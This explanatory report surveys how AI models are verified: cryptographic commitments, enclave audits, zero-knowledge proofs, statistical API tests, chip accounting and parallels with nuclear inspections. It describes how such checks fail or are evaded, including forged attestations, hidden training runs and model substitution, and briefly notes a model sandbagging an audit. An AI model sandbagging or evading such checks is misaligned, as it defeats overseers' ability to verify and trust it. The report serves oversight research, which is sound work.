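The simplest way to prove which model was audited is a cryptographic commitment. The developer runs the model's weight file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string, and publishes the string with a date. Changing one weight gives a completely different string, and nobody knows how to construct another file that produces the same string. The string reveals nothing useful about the weights.

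A commitment proves that a file shown later is the one the developer committed to. An auditor can print the hash of the model's weights in its report, and an inspector who visits six months later can hash the weights on the company's servers and compare. Both have to trust the hash function, which is very likely secure, and whoever keeps the public log of hashes.

The method fails if nobody makes the comparison on the machines customers use. It also fails if the developer commits only to the weights, because their fingerprint stays the same when the developer removes a filter or lets the model run code. In *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills*, Shen, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a registry for the packages of instructions and programs that an AI agent loads, which the weights' fingerprint also doesn't cover. A checking program hashes each package when it loads and compares it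 with the approved version. The check takes under half a millisecond, and contacting the registry takes 52 to 158 milliseconds. But the design assumes that nobody can replace the checking program inside the AI company, so it protects users from dishonest package makers but not from a dishonest AI company.

A plain hash takes minutes even for a very large model, but commitments that support later proofs take longer. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proving facts about training, took 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, or about half an hour for its largest model, which has 13 billion.

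### An audit inside a secure enclave

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer that encrypts its memory, so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or change what runs inside. Its hardware can sign an attestation, here a statement listing the hashes of the software it has loaded, using a key that never leaves the chip. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used this to design an audit for a developer and an auditor who do not trust each other:

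1. The enclave starts from published software, and both sides check the hardware's signed statement that it did so.
2. The developer uploads its weights and the auditor uploads its test questions and code, all encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
3. The enclave hashes everything it received, runs the test and releases a single overall result.
4. The hardware signs a statement that ties the result to those hashes, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.

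The attestation proves that a specific set of weights got a given score on a given test. It also settles an old dispute about developers training on test questions, because a developer that never sees the questions cannot train on them, even if it refuses to promise not to.

As Godinot and colleagues note, the auditor has to trust the hardware maker, which was Amazon in the prototype. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) adds that this trust extends to the maker's master keys, its built-in software, and its protection against attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing. Physical attacks are a particular worry when the suspect owns the machine. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the firm Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. With less than $1,000 of equipment attached to a server's memory, they extracted secret keys from enclaves on Intel and AMD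 processors and could then forge attestations.

An attestation from an enclave in the developer's own data centre is weaker evidence than one from an enclave in somebody else's. Google designs its own AI chips and runs its own cloud, so an auditor who relied on Google's hardware to check Google's models would be trusting the auditee. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on several makers' hardware and letting readers decide which attestation to believe. This makes the result harder to fake, but it also increases the risk of theft because an attacker who breaks any one of the enclaves can leak the model's weights.

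The largest model in the prototype was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which the researchers had to compress to make it fit. Processing 100,000 tokens (word fragments) cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on an ordinary processor and $0.12 on a graphics chip (GPU). The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's summary gives 21.7 times, but that matches the ratio of the ordinary processor's cost to the GPU's. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead of perhaps five times on GPUs that support enclaves.

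Compression also lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge, from 58.9% to 51.4%. The enclave can attest that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike, so a developer that serves the full version should have that version audited. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting of over 100 verification researchers, concludes that current enclaves are typically unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

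### Proving the computation

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) defines a zero-knowledge proof as one that shows a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In an audit, the statement might be that the committed model produced a particular reply to a particular prompt.

The proof system translates the model's calculations into claims about polynomials, which are expressions such as 3x² + 2x. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. If the verifier checks a claim at a point chosen at random from N possibilities, a false claim therefore survives with a probability of at most

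d / N

When N is around 2^124, as in one recent system, a cheat has essentially no chance of passing the check by luck. The auditor needs to trust the mathematics and the proof software, but not the hardware or the developer.

Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, applied such proofs to auditing. The developer commits to its training data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. An auditor can then request any calculation on the data and weights, such as a search for copyrighted pictures, and receive the answer with a proof that the developer computed it honestly. A copyright check on about 1,000 flower photographs cost $108. An audit that trained a small film recommender twice, to see how its suggestions would change, cost $8,456. Checking a proof took about 10 milliseconds.

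These models were tiny by current standards. The method reveals a model's architecture, which Anthropic does not share even with METR. It also does not show that the committed data were sound. A developer could train on tampered data and still give a valid proof that it had used that data.

By November 2026, zero-knowledge proofs were feasible for a model with 32 billion parameters. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proved all of such a model's calculations for 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and a request of that length cost 6.4 cents. In April, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) had still called these proofs prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters.

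Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, though. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights, so they suit openly released models. Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights, and Solberg reports that it has handled a model with 400.7 billion parameters, of which about 16 billion are active for each token. By default it checks only one token, the most likely next one after a passage of text. It does not check random choices between likely words, and it accepts a reply that the provider cut short as a complete, shorter one. According to Song, proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as a standard GPU server needs to read the same text. Solberg and Song both have competing systems, so an independent comparison would be useful.

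A weakness of both Sable and FlashProve is that the developer has to convert the model to whole-number arithmetic, which can change its output. The conversion is necessary because a proof needs exact results, and ordinary models use rounded decimal arithmetic, whose results can change with the order in which a chip adds numbers. The converted version of Solberg's 32-billion-parameter model picked the same most likely token as the original 86.3% of the time. The developer would have to serve the converted version to customers, and the auditor would have to test that version too.

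Song tries to avoid the conversion by proving randomly chosen pieces of the model's normal calculations. With the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation for every reply and still pass. Reducing this tolerance to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and increases the work of proving them roughly in proportion. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) made sampling work on a 70-billion-parameter model by proving only some of its layers, but in a single run. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that a full proof for a 7-billion-parameter model took 388 seconds, while its own spot check took milliseconds but gave a weaker guarantee.

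Proofs are therefore practical for occasional checks but not for every reply from a busy service. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) similarly recommends full proofs for on-demand audits, and enclaves where the parties are willing to trust the hardware.

### Testing an interface from outside

Unlike enclaves and proofs, which need the operator's help, a statistical test needs only a customer account and a copy of the declared model. The auditor sends prompts to the public service and uses the copy to calculate how likely the declared model was to produce each reply.

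Honest services also differ in hardware and settings. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) adjusts for how random a service's replies are, then counts the replies that still look improbable. It compares that count with the counts from many legitimate ways of running the model. The test stayed within its false-alarm limit for all 26 ordinary honest services it checked. After a few hundred requests, costing only cents, it could detect a provider that used a different model for 10% of requests.

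Test prompts should resemble ordinary traffic so that a provider cannot single them out, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) recommends.

The evidence improves if the operator cooperates a little. With *TOPLOC*, the provider stores a fingerprint of the model's internal activity, which takes only 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. A checker who has the model's weights repeats the calculation and compares the result with the fingerprint. The method made no errors in its developers' own tests, which included changes to the model, the prompt and the numerical precision.

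Outsiders cannot use these tests on a closed model because they have no copy of it. An auditor could collect replies through an ordinary account, then score them against the audited weights on the developer's premises. The developer could refuse to host the scoring but would have trouble preventing the auditor from collecting replies.

| Method | What a good result shows | What the auditor must trust | Largest model in the tests described | Measured cost |
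|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment that supports proofs (*zkLLMPoT*) | The file has not changed | The hash function and the public log | 13 billion parameters | 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters |
| Enclave (Schnabl and colleagues) | These weights got this score | The hardware maker | 8 billion parameters | About 48 times the cost of a GPU |
| Zero-knowledge proof (FlashProve) | The committed model produces the checked token | The mathematics and the proof software | 400.7 billion parameters | 71 to 93 times as long as reading the text |
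| Statistical test (Mei and colleagues) | The replies look like the declared model's | The auditor's own copy of the model | Any model the auditor can run | Cents, plus a few minutes on a GPU |

### From a commitment to a customer's reply

Suppose our developer wants its insurer to know that the audited chatbot is the one customers use. In March it hashes a package containing the chatbot's weights, filters, standing instructions and list of available tools, and publishes the resulting string, which begins 7f3a.

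In April the auditor runs its 40 hacking exercises in an enclave. The enclave hashes the package, gets 7f3a, and signs a statement that this package solved two of the exercises. The insurer then writes a policy that covers only harm caused by the package with that hash.

Starting in May, the developer also serves customers from enclaves. Each reply arrives with a signed statement containing the hashes of the package, the prompt and the reply. The customer's software looks up the package hash, 7f3a, in the public log, finds the audit result and accepts the reply.

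In June an engineer lets the chatbot run code. This changes the package's hash but not the weights, so nobody would notice if the commitment covered only the weights. The customer's software cannot find the new hash in the log, so it raises an alarm on the next reply. The insurer learns that its evidence is out of date, even if the engineer made an honest mistake.

If enclaves are too slow for every reply, customers could ask for proofs afterwards. If the developer secretly uses a cheaper model for 5% of replies, a customer who picks 59 past replies at random has a 95% chance of picking at least one from the cheaper model (1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 0.95). At Solberg's price, 59 proofs would cost less than $4. The developer must send the replies before it learns which ones it has to prove. It must also serve the whole-number version of the model, or honest replies would fail too.

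However, an enclave will faithfully sign the low score of a model that sandbags.

### Why a proof cannot reveal another model

The insurer knows a lot about package 7f3a but nothing about the developer's internal coding model. That model has no customers who could notice a reply without a valid attestation. A proof links a particular output to a particular model, so it can't show whether the developer has other models.

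A developer can't prove that its list of models is complete by signing it. To look for undeclared models, an inspector has to account for something that training any powerful model takes, such as thousands of specialised chips, a lot of electricity or people who know about it.

### Counting chips and computing time

Take a training run of 10^26 calculations, the threshold in New York's RAISE Act. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip introduced in 2022, can do about 10^15 calculations a second, and might manage 40% of that during training. A run of this size therefore needs

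10^26 / (4 × 10^14 × 86,400) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. That is about 96 days on 30,000 chips.

A developer with 50,000 such chips has about 18 million chip-days a year, so a hidden run would use 16% of them and be hard to explain away. For a developer with 500,000 chips, the same run would use 1.6%, which could easily be hidden among failed experiments, idle machines and customer traffic. Accounts accurate to within 5% would not expose it. Chip accounting is therefore weakest at the largest developers, and it would rarely detect fine-tuning of an existing model, which takes far less computing.

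Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty accounting for material. If a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, 80 kilograms could go missing unnoticed, which is ten times the amount the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats as enough for a bomb.

In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what the chips were doing as well as how many there were. Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights it was working on. Inspectors would compare the fingerprints from a random sample of chips with the developer's training records. If 1% of the chips had done undeclared work, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, but inspectors could detect the work only if that chip had recorded a fingerprint while doing it.

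Inspectors can sample only the chips they know about. Few companies make the most advanced chips, so a register that starts at the factory is feasible, but some chips are diverted after they are sold. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024. A buyer with 10,000 chips as fast as the H100 could complete a run of 10^26 calculations in less than ten months. A developer could also rent chips through another company, so the register would need to include cloud customers.

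The AViD summary describes two less developed ideas. The first is to measure the chips' power use with sensors outside them, which could show roughly what kind of work the chips are doing without revealing a company's secrets. Researchers have done initial work on this. The second uses memory, and Mauricio Baker of the research organisation RAND has outlined a scheme for it. In one version of such a test, an inspector sends a machine enough random data to fill its memory and then asks for parts of it back. If the machine returns them correctly, it had no room for a hidden model during the test.

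### Training records and whistleblowers

Records of training runs let an inspector compare what a developer says it trained with the computing time it used. The most direct way to check that the records are genuine is to repeat part of a run. But different chips round numbers differently, so an honest repeat can give different weights. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* solved this for three types of Nvidia GPU by calculating more precisely than necessary and recording how the original run rounded its results. The repeated runs matched exactly, but the largest model tested had only 117 million parameters.

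The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that proving how a model was trained is much harder than proving that it produced a given reply, because training runs for a long time and every step depends on the last. For the 13-billion-parameter model, *zkLLMPoT* needed about 131 seconds to check 512 tokens. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens, so an inspector could realistically check only a sample.

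Even genuine records of declared runs leave some computing time unexplained. A gap might come from a hidden run or from the kind of careless logging that Verma and colleagues describe. If careless developers are common, inspectors will spend most of their time on gaps with innocent causes.

Staff are sometimes the only source of evidence about a model that left no records. If 50 people know about a secret project and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. With ten people, the chance falls to 18%. Real decisions are not independent, because people watch what happens to the first colleague who speaks. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees probably discouraged the rest from reporting.

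The law protects some whistleblowers. The EU's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks, but other engineers have to rely on general employment law. A company could therefore keep the employees SB 53 protects away from a secret project.

### When states hid sites or refused inspectors

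Arms inspectors have dealt with undeclared sites for decades. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared and reported nothing missing. After the war, inspectors discovered a large secret weapons programme, some of it in the complex they had been visiting. Checking the declared material had done little to show whether Iraq was trying to build a bomb.

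In 1997 the IAEA approved the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places, including undeclared ones, and lets them take environmental samples. States can choose whether to accept it. Iran began applying it in 2003 and stopped in 2006, after the agency reported Iran to the United Nations Security Council.

In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium once, but the International Atomic Energy Agency's samples suggested that it had done so several times. In February 1993 the agency demanded access to two undeclared sites that probably held waste from the separation. North Korea refused, and a month later it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency took the case to the Security Council, but its inspectors never got into the two sites, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

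The refusal was informative, because the inspectors had asked about two particular places for a stated reason. But the consequences weren't serious enough to change North Korea's mind. Iraq gave way more often after its defeat. In September 1991, inspectors found documents about Iraq's nuclear programme, and Iraqi forces responded by surrounding them in a Baghdad car park for four days. Iraq then let them leave with the documents, under pressure from a Security Council that had recently authorised a war against it.

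The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members a stronger right on paper. Any member can demand an inspection anywhere on another member's territory, and that member has no right to refuse. No country used this right in the convention's first 25 years, probably in part because an accuser who turns out to be wrong loses credibility and may face a demand in return.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to destroy. In 2017 international investigators blamed the Syrian government for an attack with sarin, a nerve gas. In 2025, after that government fell, the convention's inspectors said that more than 100 other sites might have been involved in the programme. Destroying the declared stock did a lot of good, but it didn't show that Syria had declared everything.

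In 2003 Iran delayed sampling at a workshop in Tehran and rebuilt the interior, but nuclear inspectors still found particles of enriched uranium. AI inspectors would have a harder job in this respect, because computing leaves no such residue and a developer can erase a model or copy it elsewhere before they arrive. A hidden run on 30,000 chips would need roughly 40 megawatts of electricity, which is hard to conceal, but from the outside the building would look like any other data centre. An inspection prompted by suspicion would therefore need to happen very quickly, or rely on sensors and sealed records already in place.

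### Foreign operators and openly released models

A state has no power to enter a data centre in another country. If the foreign developer wants to sell in the inspecting state, that state can require an audit for access to its market, as the EU can to some extent. A developer that sells nothing there loses nothing by refusing, so no fine the state announces will deter it. The state can then restrict the sale of chips, gather intelligence or negotiate an agreement with the developer's government.

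A foreign developer that publishes its weights gives up most of its ability to refuse an audit. Solberg ran his proofs on models from the Chinese company Alibaba without its help. Anyone can test such a model in depth, fine-tune it to bring out hidden skills, and use the statistical tests to check whether a service that claims to run it actually does. Outsiders still can't inspect the training data or the developer's unreleased models.

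An audit of an open model covers only the published file. Anyone can download the model, remove its safety training and run the result on their own machines. Comparing hashes helps only users who want the audited version, and the developer can't recall copies that have been downloaded. Auditors should therefore try to find out before release what the model could do with its safeguards removed.

### What rival states would still need

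The highest level of assurance that Brundage and colleagues propose is meant to be treaty-grade, meaning strong enough for rival governments to rely on. Some of its parts exist. Researchers have run audits in enclaves on small models, produced zero-knowledge proofs for a very large one, and tested commercial services for model substitution. They have repeated training runs exactly, but only for small models. An international register of chips, routine sampling of what those chips have done, and memory tests across whole data centres are still only proposals.

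The AViD summary identifies the biggest technical gap, which is that a state controlling a data centre can attack the hardware inside it with a budget no company could match. Attestations from that hardware are therefore unlikely to be enough on their own. Inspectors would also need independent evidence, such as power measurements, and enclosures that reveal tampering. They would have to convince the host that their sensors were not being used to spy, perhaps by publishing the sensor designs for both sides to examine.

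Governments would also have to agree on what to count. The IAEA can set its threshold at 8 kilograms of plutonium because the amount needed for a bomb changes little. A threshold of 10^26 calculations would become outdated faster, because better training methods let developers build an equally capable model with less computing. A treaty would have to lower the threshold repeatedly, and each time inspectors would have to find smaller training runs on fewer chips.
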